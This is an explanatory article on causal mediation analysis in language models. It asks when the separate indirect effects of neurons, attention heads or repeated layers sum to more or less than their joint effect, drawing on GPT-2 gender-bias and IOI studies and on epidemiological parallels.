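# When the indirect effects of single neurons and attention heads sum to more than the total effect in language models

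## The effects that are summed and the total they are compared with

Large language models are neural networks that predict how a text continues. To find out which parts produce a given prediction, researchers change one neuron or attention head at a time and measure how much the prediction changes. The method comes from causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics that divides the effect of a cause among the intermediate steps, or mediators, through which it acts. The effects measured for each part need not be shares of a whole, because their sum can be smaller or larger than the effect of changing all the parts together. A larger sum looks paradoxical because the parts seem to have more influence separately than they have together.

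Researchers have measured such an excess, though not in the study from which the question usually starts. That study, *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020), traced gender bias through GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Its single-neuron effects sum to a small fraction of the total effect, and its single-head effects sum to within about 11% of the effect of changing all heads at once. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) lists the separate effects of 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small on another task. These sum to 5.66 units, clearly more than the 4.75-unit effect of changing the same heads together.

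### Patching a component

GPT-2 is a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models. It turns each word (strictly each token, a word or a piece of one) into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes that vector up through a stack of layers. A layer does not replace the vector. It computes something from it and adds the result:

$$z_\ell = x_{\ell-1} + \sum_i h^i_\ell(x_{\ell-1}), \qquad x_\ell = z_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(z_\ell)$$

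Here $x_{\ell-1}$ is the vector that enters layer $\ell$. Each $h^i_\ell$ is an attention head, which brings in information from other positions in the text, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a block that works on each position separately. The vector $x$ is called the residual stream. Layers only add to it, so information in the stream at layer 3 can reach layer 10 without passing through any of the heads in between. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers.

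Papers define components slightly differently. Vig and colleagues treat a neuron as one number in the vector that represents a word at a given layer. They change a head by changing its attention weights, which determine how much the head draws from each word. Vaidyanathan and colleagues instead change the output that a head adds to the residual stream.

Both studies use activation patching, which needs a baseline prompt $a'$ and a changed prompt $a$. In the gender-bias study, a typical pair is "The nurse said that" and "The man said that". The experimenter runs the model on one prompt and stores the value of a component $M$, then runs it on the other prompt and overwrites $M$ with the stored value. Later layers compute as usual from the altered activations, so any difference in output from an unpatched run on the same prompt is due to the change in $M$.

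The output has to be a single number, $Y$. Many studies use the logit difference, the model's raw score for one candidate word minus its score for another, before the model converts scores to probabilities. The 26 heads above belong to such a study. Its task is indirect object identification (IOI): the model should complete "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary", and $Y$ is the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John". The baseline prompt has the same template with all names redrawn, so that no name repeats. In either case the total effect is the change in output when the whole model responds to the change of prompt:

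$$TE = Y(a) - Y(a')$$

Vig and colleagues instead divide the probability of the anti-stereotypical word by that of the stereotypical one, and express each effect as a proportional change in this ratio. After "The nurse said that", GPT-2 gives "he" a probability of about 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. After "The man said that", the probabilities are 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of 13.1. The total effect is $13.1/0.14 - 1$, or about 92.6. For any one prompt, this measure divides every effect by the same baseline ratio. This doesn't change how the effects add up, so the formulas below use plain differences.

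### Insertion and removal

A component can be patched in two directions, and the results differ. One can run the baseline prompt and give $M$ the value it had on the changed prompt, or run the changed prompt and set $M$ back:

$$\text{Insertion}(M) = Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a')$$

$$\text{Removal}(M) = Y(a) - Y(a, M(a'))$$

The first argument of $Y$ is the prompt the model runs on, and the second is the value the experimenter sets $M$ to. "Natural indirect effect" (NIE) means the insertion effect in one tradition and the removal effect in another. Judea Pearl defined it with the prompt (in his terms, the treatment) held at baseline, and Vig and colleagues follow him. Vaidyanathan and colleagues follow a convention from James Robins and Sander Greenland, in which Pearl's quantity is called the "pure" indirect effect.

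| | Insertion effect | Removal effect |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt the model runs on | baseline | changed |
| Value forced on the component | from the changed prompt | from the baseline prompt |
| Name in patching practice | denoising | noising |
| Name in Vig and colleagues | natural indirect effect (NIE) | not used |
| Name in Vaidyanathan and colleagues | pure indirect effect (PIE) | natural indirect effect (NIE) |

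The terms "noising" and "denoising" make sense because patching papers often call the changed prompt "clean" and the baseline prompt "corrupted". For head 9 of layer 9, which helps to copy the right name in the IOI task, Vaidyanathan and colleagues report an insertion effect of 2.575 and a removal effect of 0.294 on the same 1,000 prompt pairs. Mistaking one paper's NIE for the other's would therefore misstate this head's effect by a factor of almost nine.

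### The joint effect as yardstick

The joint effect of a set of components $C$ is the effect of patching all of them in one run. Its summed effect is the sum of the effects of patching each component in a separate run. There is an excess if the summed effect is larger than the joint effect, and a shortfall if it is smaller. Effects keep their signs when they are added. Five of the 26 removal effects that add up to 5.66 are negative, meaning that resetting any one of those five heads raises the logit difference instead of lowering it.

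The right comparison for a sum of individual effects is the joint effect of patching the same components together, in the same direction. For the neurons that Vig and colleagues study, this joint effect equals the total effect. Their two prompts differ only in the profession word, and they patch the activations that represent that word, from the embedding layer upwards. Patching all of these activations at once puts the model in exactly the state it would have reached on the changed prompt.

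For attention heads, the joint effect of patching all of them can differ from the total effect. In this part of the study, the prompt ends in a pronoun, as in "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", and the experimenters replace "she" with "he". The new pronoun changes which heads attend to what, but its own vector also enters the residual stream and may affect the prediction directly. Patching all heads leaves out this direct effect. Suppose the total effect is 10, the joint effect of all heads is 6 and the separate head effects sum to 8. The sum is below the total effect, but it exceeds the joint effect by 2, and this is the heads' excess. If the direct effect pushes the other way, the joint effect might be 12, and a sum of 11 would be above the total effect without any excess over the joint effect.

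In the IOI results, the size of the excess depends on whether the sum is compared with the joint effect of the same heads. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues reset all 144 heads to baseline, the logit difference fell by 3.68, less than the 4.75 it fell when they reset only the 26. The individual effects of the 26 heads sum to 5.66, which exceeds their joint effect of 4.75 by 0.91. Using 3.68 instead would make the excess seem to be 1.98. The sum and the joint effect also need to come from the same direction of intervention. The insertion effects of the 26 heads sum to only 3.51, but whether that exceeds their joint insertion effect is unknown because the paper does not report it.

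The paper gives no confidence interval for the sum, but the half-widths of the 26 single-head intervals add up to 0.72, and the joint effect has a half-width of 0.14. The interval for the difference therefore extends at most 0.86 to either side, even if all the errors move together. Since the excess is 0.91, this interval narrowly excludes zero.

### An excess is a negative interaction

Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove an identity that ties the two quantities together. Write $Y(S)$ for the output on the changed prompt when every component in the set $S$ is back at its baseline value, so that $Y(\emptyset)$ is the output of the untouched run. Then for any set $C$

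$$Y(\emptyset) - Y(C) = \sum_{M \in C} \big[\,Y(\emptyset) - Y(\{M\})\,\big] + \sum_{T \subseteq C,\ |T| \ge 2} \mathrm{xINT}(T)$$

$$\mathrm{xINT}(T) = -\sum_{R \subseteq T} (-1)^{|T|-|R|}\, Y(R)$$

The joint effect equals the summed effect plus the interactions of all pairs, triples and larger sets. In the proof, every intermediate output $Y(R)$ enters the grand sum once for each set that contains $R$, with alternating signs. The alternating binomial coefficients sum to zero, so only the outputs of the untouched run and the fully patched run remain.

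With two components, $A$ and $B$, there is one interaction term:

$$\mathrm{xINT}(A,B) = Y(\{A\}) + Y(\{B\}) - Y(\{A,B\}) - Y(\emptyset)$$

Adding this to the two removal effects, $Y(\emptyset) - Y(\{A\})$ and $Y(\emptyset) - Y(\{B\})$, gives $Y(\emptyset) - Y(\{A,B\})$, the joint effect. The same term can also be grouped as

$$\mathrm{xINT}(A,B) = \big[\,Y(\{B\}) - Y(\{A,B\})\,\big] - \big[\,Y(\emptyset) - Y(\{A\})\,\big]$$

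which is the removal effect of $A$ once $B$ is already gone, minus the removal effect of $A$ in the intact model. If the interaction is negative, each component matters less after the loss of the other, and the separate effects overshoot.

The interaction between two components can be negative or positive, as two measured pairs show. In the IOI task, removing head 5 of layer 5 lowers the logit difference by 1.082, and removing head 6 of layer 8 lowers it by 1.214, for a sum of 2.296. Removing both lowers it by only 1.793, so the interaction is −0.503 and there is an excess. In the second task, GPT-2 small must complete a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. Replacing the output of the layer-1 MLP with its average over baseline prompts lowers the task score by 0.374, and doing the same to the layer-2 MLP lowers it by 0.517, for a sum of 0.891.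 Replacing both lowers it by 1.107, so the interaction is +0.216 and there is a shortfall.

Nobody can measure every interaction term for larger sets, since even 26 heads have more than 67 million subsets with two or more members. The net interaction can be found with a single subtraction, though, and for the IOI heads it is 4.75 − 5.66 = −0.91. This net includes both positive and negative terms. Vaidyanathan and colleagues paired each of four heads in layers 7 and 8 with 11 others from the 26. Of these 44 pairs, 36 have negative interactions, and the eight positive ones each involve one of two heads that write the wrong name.

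The identity also applies to groups of heads. Resetting the 118 heads outside the circuit lowers the logit difference by 1.44 when the 26 heads in the circuit are intact, but raises it by 1.08 when those 26 are already reset. The gap between these two effects, −2.52, is the interaction between the groups, and it explains why resetting all the heads lowers the logit difference less than resetting the circuit alone.

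So "excess" and "negative net interaction" are two names for the same quantity, and the second cannot explain the first. An explanation has to show why the interaction is negative, based on how the network computes or how the experimenter measures. The identity holds for any output measure $Y$, but the size and even the sign of the interaction can depend on the choice of $Y$.

The direction of patching can also reverse the sign. If $A$ and $B$ together carry all of the prompt's influence and neither feeds the other, then restoring $A$ to its baseline value in the changed run leaves the model in the same state as inserting $B$ into the baseline run. Substituting one for the other in the two-component formula reverses the sign of the interaction, so if the removal effects sum to more than the joint effect, the insertion effects fall short of it by the same amount. In a transformer, heads do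 feed one another and the residual stream bypasses them, so this symmetry need not hold. Still, a claim that the indirect effects sum to more than the joint effect is incomplete unless it states the direction of patching.

### Direct and indirect effects through one component

A different question about adding up often gets mixed in with this one. It concerns a single component: do the influence that passes through it and the influence that goes around it add up to the total effect? Define the direct effect as what remains of the change when $M$ stays at baseline, $\text{Direct}(M) = Y(a, M(a')) - Y(a')$. Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that

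$$TE = \text{Insertion}(M) + \text{Direct}(M) + \text{INT}(M)$$

where INT is the interaction between $M$ and everything that bypasses it. It is also the gap between the two patching directions, since $\text{Removal}(M) = \text{Insertion}(M) + \text{INT}(M)$. Removal and direct effect therefore always add up to the total exactly, while insertion and direct effect do so only if INT is zero. Epidemiologists know this choice well: as *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* puts it, one can define the two effects so that they sum to the total despite interaction, generally by letting one or both of them include it. Vig and colleagues paired insertion with the direct effect, which left the matter open, and found that the sum came close to the total for attention heads.

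That finding does not show whether the effects of many heads add up to their joint effect. Suppose the prompt affects $A$, $A$ affects $B$, and only $B$ affects the output directly, with every step linear and a total effect of 10. $A$ and $B$ each have an indirect effect of 10 and a direct effect of 0. For each component, the direct and indirect effects sum to the total effect, but the two indirect effects sum to 20, while the joint effect is 10.

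### The precedent in epidemiology

Epidemiologists have long dealt with effects that sum to more than the total. The attributable fraction of a risk factor is a removal effect: the share of cases that would not occur without that factor. Lee and Wu (2023), in *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data*, quote a large study of disease burden that attributed 39.1% of worldwide deaths from oesophageal cancer to smoking, 31.8% to alcohol, 19.0% to a diet low in fruit, 18.6% to high body mass index and 7.3% to chewing tobacco. These fractions sum to 115.8%. A death that would not have occurred without both smoking and alcohol is counted in full under each, because removing either would have prevented it.

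Their other example, deaths from oral cancer among men in Taiwan, has just two exposures and follows the algebra above step by step. Lee and Wu attribute 19.7% of these deaths to smoking alone, 18.5% to chewing betel quid alone, 27.1% to the two in combination and 34.7% to other causes. Ending smoking would prevent the deaths attributed to smoking alone and to the combination, 46.8% in total, and ending betel chewing would likewise prevent 45.6%. These effects sum to 92.4%, but ending both habits would prevent only 65.3%. The excess of 27.1 points is easy to miss because the sum is below 100%. Starting instead from a population with neither habit, smoking alone adds 19.7 points and betel chewing alone adds 18.5. Their sum, 38.2, is less than 65.3 by the same 27.1 points. All these shares depend on assumptions that Lee and Wu concede are difficult to check, including that neither exposure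 ever prevents the disease.

One response is to list the interactions separately, which is how Lee and Wu get back to 100%. Shrinking the individual fractions until they sum to 100% should be avoided. *Health Equity and the Fallacy of Treating Causes of Population Health* (Krieger, 2017) calls it an error to force the causes of health to sum to 100%. The paper gives a famous 1981 study of the causes of cancer as an example and notes that clear refutations go back 80 years.

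The proportions of an effect that several mediators carry can also total more than 100%, even when all of them act in the same direction, because the mediators affect one another or interact. *Mendelian randomisation for mediation analysis* reports simulations in which one mediator caused another. Analysing each mediator separately and adding the results counted the later mediator's effect twice. When the mediators did not cause one another, the separate and joint analyses agreed. *Semaglutide and cardiovascular risk reduction* provides an example from a trial of the weight-loss drug. Body weight and waist circumference together account for an estimated 12.3% of the drug's protection against cardiovascular events, less than either accounts for separately. The confidence interval runs from −42.6% to 92.6%, so the figures illustrate the pattern but do not establish it.

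Networks differ from patients mainly in lacking that uncertainty. Each patient in the trial took either semaglutide or a placebo, so statisticians must infer the outcome under the other treatment from other people, which risks confounding. Researchers can run the same sentence through a language model under every intervention, as Vig and colleagues point out. Hidden differences between the cases compared therefore cannot be the reason when the effects of GPT-2's heads sum to more than their joint effect.

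## What the GPT-2 gender bias study found

Vig and colleagues' study does not establish that separate indirect effects sum to more than the total effect. It compared a sum of separate effects with the matching joint effect twice, once for neurons and once for attention heads. The neuron effects summed to far less than their joint effect. For the heads, the sum and the joint effect differed slightly, but the published text does not show which was larger.

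Two papers cover these experiments. *Investigating Gender Bias in Language Models Using Causal Mediation Analysis*, by Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (NeurIPS machine-learning conference, 2020), describes the design and shows where in the network the effects lie. Only the other, longer article compares the sums with joint effects, and it also includes tests on other language models.

### Prompts and measure

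The neuron experiments use short sentence openings about a person's profession. Vig and colleagues combined 17 templates with 169 professions to get 2,873 prompts, such as "The nurse said that" and "The nurse drove because". In each prompt, they replaced the profession with an explicitly gendered word that goes against the stereotype, so "nurse" became "man" and "doctor" became "woman". They then compared the probabilities of "he" and "she" as the next word. They used only professions that GPT-2 represents as a single token, so every swap replaces one word vector with another.

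The attention experiments use longer sentences from Winobias and Winogender, two datasets for testing whether software relies on stereotypes to decide whom a pronoun refers to. For example, "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she" can continue with "was caring", which suggests that "she" is the nurse, or "was screaming", which suggests that "she" is the farmer. The researchers changed "she" to "he" and compared the probabilities of the two continuations. Winobias had 160 usable sentences in its development set and 130 in its test set, and Winogender had 44.

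For most of the results, they then dropped every sentence with a negative total effect and the weakest quarter of those with a positive one. This left 87 of the 160 development sentences for GPT-2 small and raised its average total effect from 0.115 to 0.249. The head results therefore describe sentences on which the model clearly shows the bias.

Both experiments average the ratio measure over all prompts. If $y(u)$ is the ratio of the anti-stereotypical to the stereotypical probability for prompt $u$, the effect of an intervention is:

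$$\text{Effect} = \mathbb{E}_u\left[\frac{y_{\text{after}}(u)}{y_{\text{before}}(u)} - 1\right]$$

An effect of 0.05 means the ratio rises by 5% on average, so the total effect of 92.6 for "The nurse said that" means it rises to nearly 94 times its starting value.

Vig and colleagues divide by each prompt's starting ratio because these ratios vary widely. In the smallest model, the probability of "he" after "The … said that" ranges from 1.1% to 31.8% across professions. Dividing this way gives the most weight to prompts with very low starting ratios. In GPT-2 small, the average total effect is about 129 for professions stereotyped as one gender and about 15 for those stereotyped as the other.

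The researchers tested five versions of GPT-2, from a distilled model with 82 million parameters (a small network trained to imitate a larger one) to GPT-2 XL with about 1.6 billion. The average total effects range from 97 to 225 on the profession prompts, from 0.12 to 1.05 on the filtered Winobias sentences, and from 0.08 to 0.36 on Winogender. Vig and colleagues suggest that the profession prompts produce larger effects because the bias comes directly from the representation of one word, whereas the other sentences require working out whom the pronoun refers to. GPT-2 small with random weights has a total effect of only 0.12 on the profession prompts, compared with 112.3 for the trained model, so the effect comes from training.

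### Neurons fall far short of their joint effect

The researchers measured the insertion effects of single neurons in every layer by replacing one number at a time in the vector for the profession word. They then added up these effects and compared the sum with the effect of replacing all these numbers at once.

| Version of GPT-2 | Parameters (millions) | Summed effect | Joint effect | Sum as share of joint effect |
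|---|---|---|---|---|
| distilled | 82 | 6.8 | 130.9 | 5.2% |
| small | 117 | 4.0 | 112.3 | 3.6% |
| medium | 345 | 3.5 | 116.0 | 3.0% |
| large | 774 | 2.1 | 96.9 | 2.2% |
| XL | 1,558 | 2.9 | 225.2 | 1.3% |

The joint effects in the table equal the total effects, because patching every neuron recreates the changed run. Patching only the embedding layer, which holds the vector the model looks up for each word before computing anything else, also recreates that run, since replacing the whole embedding of "nurse" with that of "man" turns one prompt into the other.

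In all five models, the sum of the neurons' separate effects falls far short of their joint effect, and the shortfall widens with model size. The sum is about a nineteenth of the joint effect in the distilled model and less than a seventieth in GPT-2 XL. In GPT-2 small, the interaction is 112.3 − 4.0 = 108.3, or 96% of the joint effect. Vig and colleagues conclude that neurons combine synergistically, meaning that together they do far more than their separate effects would suggest. In the terms used here, synergy is a shortfall of indirect effects, not an excess, because the separate effects sum to less than the joint effect.

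The separate effects sum to far less than the joint effect even among the neurons that raise the ratio most, so cancellation between positive and negative effects cannot explain the gap, though some neurons do have negative effects. The researchers ranked the neurons of GPT-2 small by their separate effects and patched them in growing groups, adding 96 at a time. The top 4%, about 400 of nearly 10,000 neurons, together match the full joint effect of 112.3. Yet the strongest 5% of neurons in each layer have average separate effects of about 0.05 at most, and 400 neurons at 0.05 each would sum to only 20.

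This shortfall is surprising because the study's design favours an excess. If neuron effects added up, those in the embedding layer alone would sum to the total effect. Later layers carry much of the same information (neurons at the same position in successive layers often have similar effects), so counting them too would normally push the sum above the total. Interactions between neurons outweigh this double counting by a wide margin. The ratio measure may be part of the reason, because equal steps in the logit difference multiply the ratio instead of adding to it, so many small steps compound.

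### Attention heads come close to theirs

The head experiments change less of the model. Vig and colleagues overwrote each head's attention weights only for the pronoun, which is the last word of the prompt. GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so changing the last word doesn't affect what the model computes for earlier words, and the pronoun's attention is the only attention within the prompt that differs between its two versions. In a patched run, the head spreads its attention over "nurse", "farmer" and the other words as it would after "he", but the pronoun's embedding is still that of "she". In every GPT-2 model except the distilled one, the joint indirect effect of the heads is larger than the direct effect that bypasses them, so most of the influence passes through attention.

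On the Winobias sentences, the sum of the separate head effects differs from the joint effect by 0.7% to 11.3%. The article's text reports only the size of these differences, not whether the sum is above or below the joint effect in any of the five models. The underlying values are plotted in a bar chart, without a table.

Even if the largest gap were an excess, it would be proportionally smaller than the one in the IOI circuit, where the removal effects of 26 heads sum to about 19% more than their joint effect. It would also be based on only 61 to 101 sentences, the size of the filtered Winobias set depending on the model, and the text gives no margin of error for the gap. The study therefore neither demonstrates an excess for heads nor rules out a small one.

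Vig and colleagues take the small gap as a sign that heads work mostly independently and capture different aspects of the bias. The attention patterns of the three heads with the largest effects in GPT-2 small support this. In the nurse-and-farmer example, one head attends to the profession that fits the stereotype, another to the words just after it, and the third to the other person in the sentence.

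However, a small gap between the sum and the joint effect shows only that the interactions nearly cancel. Individual interactions may still be large, as when two heads reinforce each other while another pair overlap. Vig and colleagues note, when discussing how to choose the most influential groups of heads or neurons, that the effects violate diminishing returns, the property that a component never adds more to a large group than to a smaller group within it. Strictly additive effects would satisfy this property because each component would add the same amount to every group. The violation therefore means that the effects are not additive and that some components reinforce one another.

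### Results that resemble an excess

Several other findings could give the impression that the effects of the parts add up to more than the effect of the whole. On Winobias, patching 10 of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small is enough to match the effect of patching all of them. The researchers found these heads with a greedy search, which at each step adds the head that most increases the joint effect. The first six come from layers 4 and 5. In the other models for which the article gives figures, 6% to 8% of heads are enough on Winobias, and 4% or 5% on Winogender.

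This is possible because many of the remaining heads reduce the effect. Suppose four heads have effects of 6, 2, −1 and −1 and don't interact. Their sum and their joint effect are both 6, but the first head alone also has an effect of 6, and the first two together have an effect of 8. So a small group can match or exceed the joint effect of the full set even when the individual effects don't sum to more than that joint effect. The same holds for the 4% of neurons that match the full neuron effect, where the sum is far smaller than the joint effect.

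Vig and colleagues also found that the direct and indirect effects of the heads roughly add up to the total effect, both for single heads and for all heads together. Since removal and direct effects always sum exactly to the total, the joint insertion and joint removal effects of the heads must be close to each other. The direction of patching therefore makes little difference to the joint effect on these sentences. This doesn't show whether the effects of individual heads add up to their joint effect.

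The article also tests this agreement directly by comparing the insertion and removal effects of every head on every Winobias sentence. A straight line fitted to these pairs of effects has a slope of 1.04 and an intercept of 0.00, so the two effects are about equal on average. The line accounts for 78% of the variation ($R^2 = 0.78$), but for a given head and sentence, inserting the changed weights can have a noticeably different effect from removing them.

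### Later measurements

The original researchers also applied parts of their analysis to Transformer-XL, XLNet and three models from the BERT family, which learn by filling in missing words. They mapped the effects of heads and neurons in these models and reported total effects, but published the comparison of summed effects with joint effects only for GPT-2.

In *What Changed?*, Jeoung and Diesner (2022) used the same measure to study how attempts to reduce gender bias alter a model. They trained GPT-2 small and BERT further, either on text with gendered words swapped or with stronger dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. They also fine-tuned models to detect toxic comments.

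Jeoung and Diesner report total effects, the indirect effects of the strongest 2.5% of neurons, and the attention patterns of the top three heads on a pair of sentences. The strongest neurons lie in the embedding layer and the layer above it, confirming the original study's finding. The top heads differ between versions of the model. Jeoung and Diesner do not report a sum of separate effects, so their results don't show whether the neuron effects add up to the total effect. Their total effects are also hard to interpret. The overall figure for the original model, 2.865, is lower than the figures for both male professions (3.964) and female professions (30.227), so the three are apparently not averages over the same prompts.

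Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the insertion and removal effects of every attention head in GPT-2 small on several tasks, including gender bias. They ranked the heads by each effect and compared the two rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones.

| Task | Change to the prompt | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | one word, singular or plural | 0.996 |
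| IOI | the two names swapped | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | as in Vig and colleagues | 0.603 |
| Greater-than (completing a year) | starting year replaced | 0.513 |
| IOI | all names redrawn | 0.509 |

A value of 0.603 means that the heads' order of importance depends considerably on the direction of patching. A researcher listing the heads most responsible for gender bias could get a different list after switching from insertion to removal.

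Vaidyanathan and colleagues nevertheless offer an explanation for why the original study saw so little interaction on Winobias. They prove an upper limit on the interaction between a head $M$ and everything that bypasses it:

$$|\text{INT}| \le \|\delta_M\| \cdot \|\delta_B\| \cdot \max \|\nabla^2 \Psi\|$$

Here $\delta_M$ is the change in the head's output between the two prompts, and $\delta_B$ is the change in what bypasses the head. The last factor measures how sharply the response of the rest of the network curves. If that response is linear, the interaction is zero however large the changes are. Replacing "she" with "he" alters the prompt very little, so both changes should be small, and so should the limit on the interaction.

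The argument is plausible, but the researchers inferred it from the inequality and did not report the size of these changes on Winobias. A one-word change also doesn't guarantee a high correlation, since the agreement and gender bias tasks both change one word but have correlations of 0.996 and 0.603. The choice of prompts may explain some of the difference. Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the task only "gender bias", but if they used the profession prompts, changing "nurse" to "man" is a larger change than changing "she" to "he".

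The two statistics also weight heads differently. An $R^2$ of 0.78 corresponds to an ordinary correlation of about 0.88, which a few heads with large effects can dominate. A rank correlation gives every head equal weight, including the many with effects close to zero, whose order can change with tiny differences. In addition, one study patches attention weights while the other patches head outputs. Interaction on Winobias can therefore be small in absolute terms even though the rankings for gender bias disagree.

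Neither study gives the sum of the heads' removal effects on the gender-bias prompts, so it is not known whether the effects of removing heads one at a time would sum to more than the total effect. The gap of 0.7% to 11.3% applies only to insertion, and a rank correlation doesn't show what the effects sum to.

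## Experiments in which the sum exceeds the joint effect

In two papers from 2026, the separate effects of a set of components clearly sum to more than their joint effect. One studies attention heads in GPT-2 small, and the other studies Accordion, a language model that can run some of its layers twice. In both models, removing a large set of components can do less damage than removing only part of that set. Neither paper shows an excess for single neurons. GPT-2 small also contains sets of heads and MLPs whose separate effects sum to less than their joint effect.

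### Attention heads in the IOI circuit

Kevin Wang and colleagues mapped the IOI circuit in 2023 and grouped its 26 heads by function. Duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads detect that a name occurs twice. S-inhibition heads pass this information to later heads, which then attend less to the repeated name. Three name movers copy the remaining name to the output, while two negative name movers push the output towards the wrong name. Wang and colleagues found eight backup name movers by removing the three name movers and looking for other heads that then had a direct effect on the output.

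Vaidyanathan and colleagues reset these 26 heads as one group and the other 118 heads as another. The two effects, 4.75 and 1.44, sum to 6.19, about 68% more than the effect of resetting all 144 heads together, 3.68. The excess for the circuit's single heads was only 19%.

The two groups have an interaction of −2.52 because the outside heads promote the right name while the circuit is intact but the wrong name once the circuit is reset. Resetting the outside heads first reduces the circuit's effect from 4.75 to 2.24, which gives the same interaction of about −2.5.

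Resetting every head does less damage than resetting the circuit alone on 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs, and the 95% margin of error on the interaction is only 0.08, so a few unusual prompts cannot explain this result. Vaidyanathan and colleagues also cite a related 2024 observation by Shi and colleagues, who removed connections between components instead of the components. Removing connections throughout the model had less impact than removing only those in the IOI circuit.

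The size of the excess depends on how one divides the model into parts. Each of the two group effects is a joint effect, so their sum, 6.19, leaves out any interaction within the groups. Measuring the circuit's heads one at a time, while keeping the outside heads as a block, raises the sum to 5.66 + 1.44 = 7.10, or 1.9 times the joint effect.

The paper lists values only for the 26 heads in the circuit, so the effects of all 144 single heads can't be summed exactly. It also ranks those 26 among all 144, so the value of each head outside the circuit must lie between listed values. These limits are loose and put the sum for all 144 heads anywhere between about 0 and 11. The ratio of 1.7 therefore describes two groups of heads, and it can't be used to infer how far the sum of all 144 separate effects would exceed their joint effect.

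The single-head values do show where the excess inside the circuit comes from. Adding them up by function gives the following sums:

| Heads in the circuit | Number | Sum of removal effects |
|---|---|---|
| S-inhibition | 4 | 3.67 |
| Induction | 4 | 2.01 |
| Duplicate-token | 3 | 0.90 |
| Previous-token | 2 | 0.51 |
| Backup name movers | 8 | 0.45 |
| Name movers | 3 | 0.20 |
| Negative name movers | 2 | −2.08 |
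| All | 26 | 5.66 |

The effects of the 13 heads that detect the repeated name and pass on this information sum to 7.09, about one and a half times the joint effect of the whole circuit. The name movers, which write the answer, add only 0.20, and the two negative name movers subtract 2.08. The sum for all these heads exceeds the joint effect by only 19% because large effects of opposite sign partly cancel.

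Interactions cancel in a similar way. The 36 interactions between an S-inhibition head and a duplicate-token, induction or previous-token head are all negative and add up to −3.49. The eight between an S-inhibition head and a negative name mover are all positive and add up to +2.62. All 44 sum to −0.87, close to the circuit's net interaction of −0.91.

That near-match does not mean that the other heads act independently. The 26 heads form 325 pairs, and this count omits 281 of them, along with all interactions among three or more heads. The paper gives values for eight of the missing pairs, each pairing name mover 9 in layer 9 with one of the backups, and these add up to about +0.3. The missing interactions must roughly cancel, but some are large. For example, resetting negative name mover 7 in layer 10 normally raises the logit difference by 1.25. After the three name movers are reset, resetting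 this head lowers it by 0.27, an interaction of about +1.5.

### Repeated layers in Accordion

The larger excesses come from a different kind of component. *Elastic-Depth Inference via Fixed-Prefix Layer Looping* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) introduces Accordion, a 24-layer model that lets users choose how much computation to use on a text. It can run layers 7 to 18 twice, and users can repeat none of these layers, the first three, six or nine, or all twelve.

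A repeated layer uses the same weights both times, but its second pass reads the residual stream after the first pass has updated it. The second pass adds two more updates, one from attention and one from a mixture of experts. The mixture of experts replaces the MLP with a pool of small networks, from which the layer selects eight for each token. Learned factors scale both updates, so the second pass can be weaker than the first.

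To find out what the second passes contribute, Zhang and colleagues took the model with all twelve repetitions and deleted both second-pass updates of a chosen layer. They left the layer's first pass alone and recomputed everything downstream. They used 1,800 documents that the model had not trained on, split equally among web text, mathematics and code, with 1,024 predictions per document.

The output measure is the model's loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gives to the actual next token. Loss is measured in nats, and a millinat is a thousandth of a nat. The intact model has a loss of 1.567 nats per token. An increase of 24.65 millinats means that the geometric mean of the probabilities given to the correct tokens falls by about 2.4%.

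Removing the second passes of layers 7, 8 and 9, each in a separate run, produces increases that sum to 24.65 millinats per token. Removing all three together produces an increase of 8.07, so the sum is about three times the joint effect. For the other three blocks of neighbouring layers (10–12, 13–15 and 16–18), the sum is between 3.4 and 6.5 times the joint effect.

By contrast, for sets of three layers spaced four apart, the sum of the separate effects is within about 5% of the joint effect in all four sets the researchers tested. For layers 7, 11 and 15, the separate effects sum to 16.32 and the joint effect is 16.49.

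Across all twelve repetitions, the effects of removing each second pass separately sum to 53.30 millinats, while removing all the second passes together has an effect of 13.38 millinats. This joint effect is the whole benefit of the extra depth, because the model without second passes is exactly the model with no repetition. Adding up the single-layer effects would therefore overstate that benefit about fourfold.

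As in the IOI circuit, removing more components can raise the loss less. Deleting the second pass of layer 8 alone raises the loss by 9.07 millinats, more than deleting the second passes of layers 7, 8 and 9 together. Removing the six repetitions of odd-numbered layers raises it by 23.83 millinats and removing the six of even-numbered layers raises it by 23.20, but removing all twelve raises it by only 13.38. So once the odd repetitions are gone, deleting the even ones lowers the loss by 10.45 millinats. Their effect changes sign, as the effect of the outside heads does in GPT-2.

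Dividing the second passes by type gives a similar excess. Removing all the second attention updates has an effect of 16.94 millinats, and removing all the second expert updates has an effect of 38.23. These sum to 55.17, compared with the same joint effect of 13.38. Zhang and colleagues repeated these measurements after fine-tuning the model on conversations and again after reinforcement learning. The sum rose to 72.83 and then 76.85, while the joint effect fell to 9.66 and then 7.22. The ratio of the sum to the joint effect therefore rose from about 4 to 7.5 and then to nearly 11.

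During training, the model ran only the five allowed patterns of repetition, each starting at layer 7 without gaps. Deleting any single repetition leaves eleven, a pattern that never occurred in training. Deleting all twelve, or the last three, six or nine, leaves a pattern that did. Part of the excess could therefore arise because the separate removals disturb the model in a way that the joint removal does not.

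However, the familiarity of the joint pattern cannot fully explain why the sum exceeds the joint effect. Removing layers 7–9, 10–12 or 13–15 also leaves a pattern that never occurred in training, but the sums are still 3.1 to 6.5 times the joint effects. The ratios are similar, 3.4 to 6.1, for the blocks whose removal restores a trained pattern.

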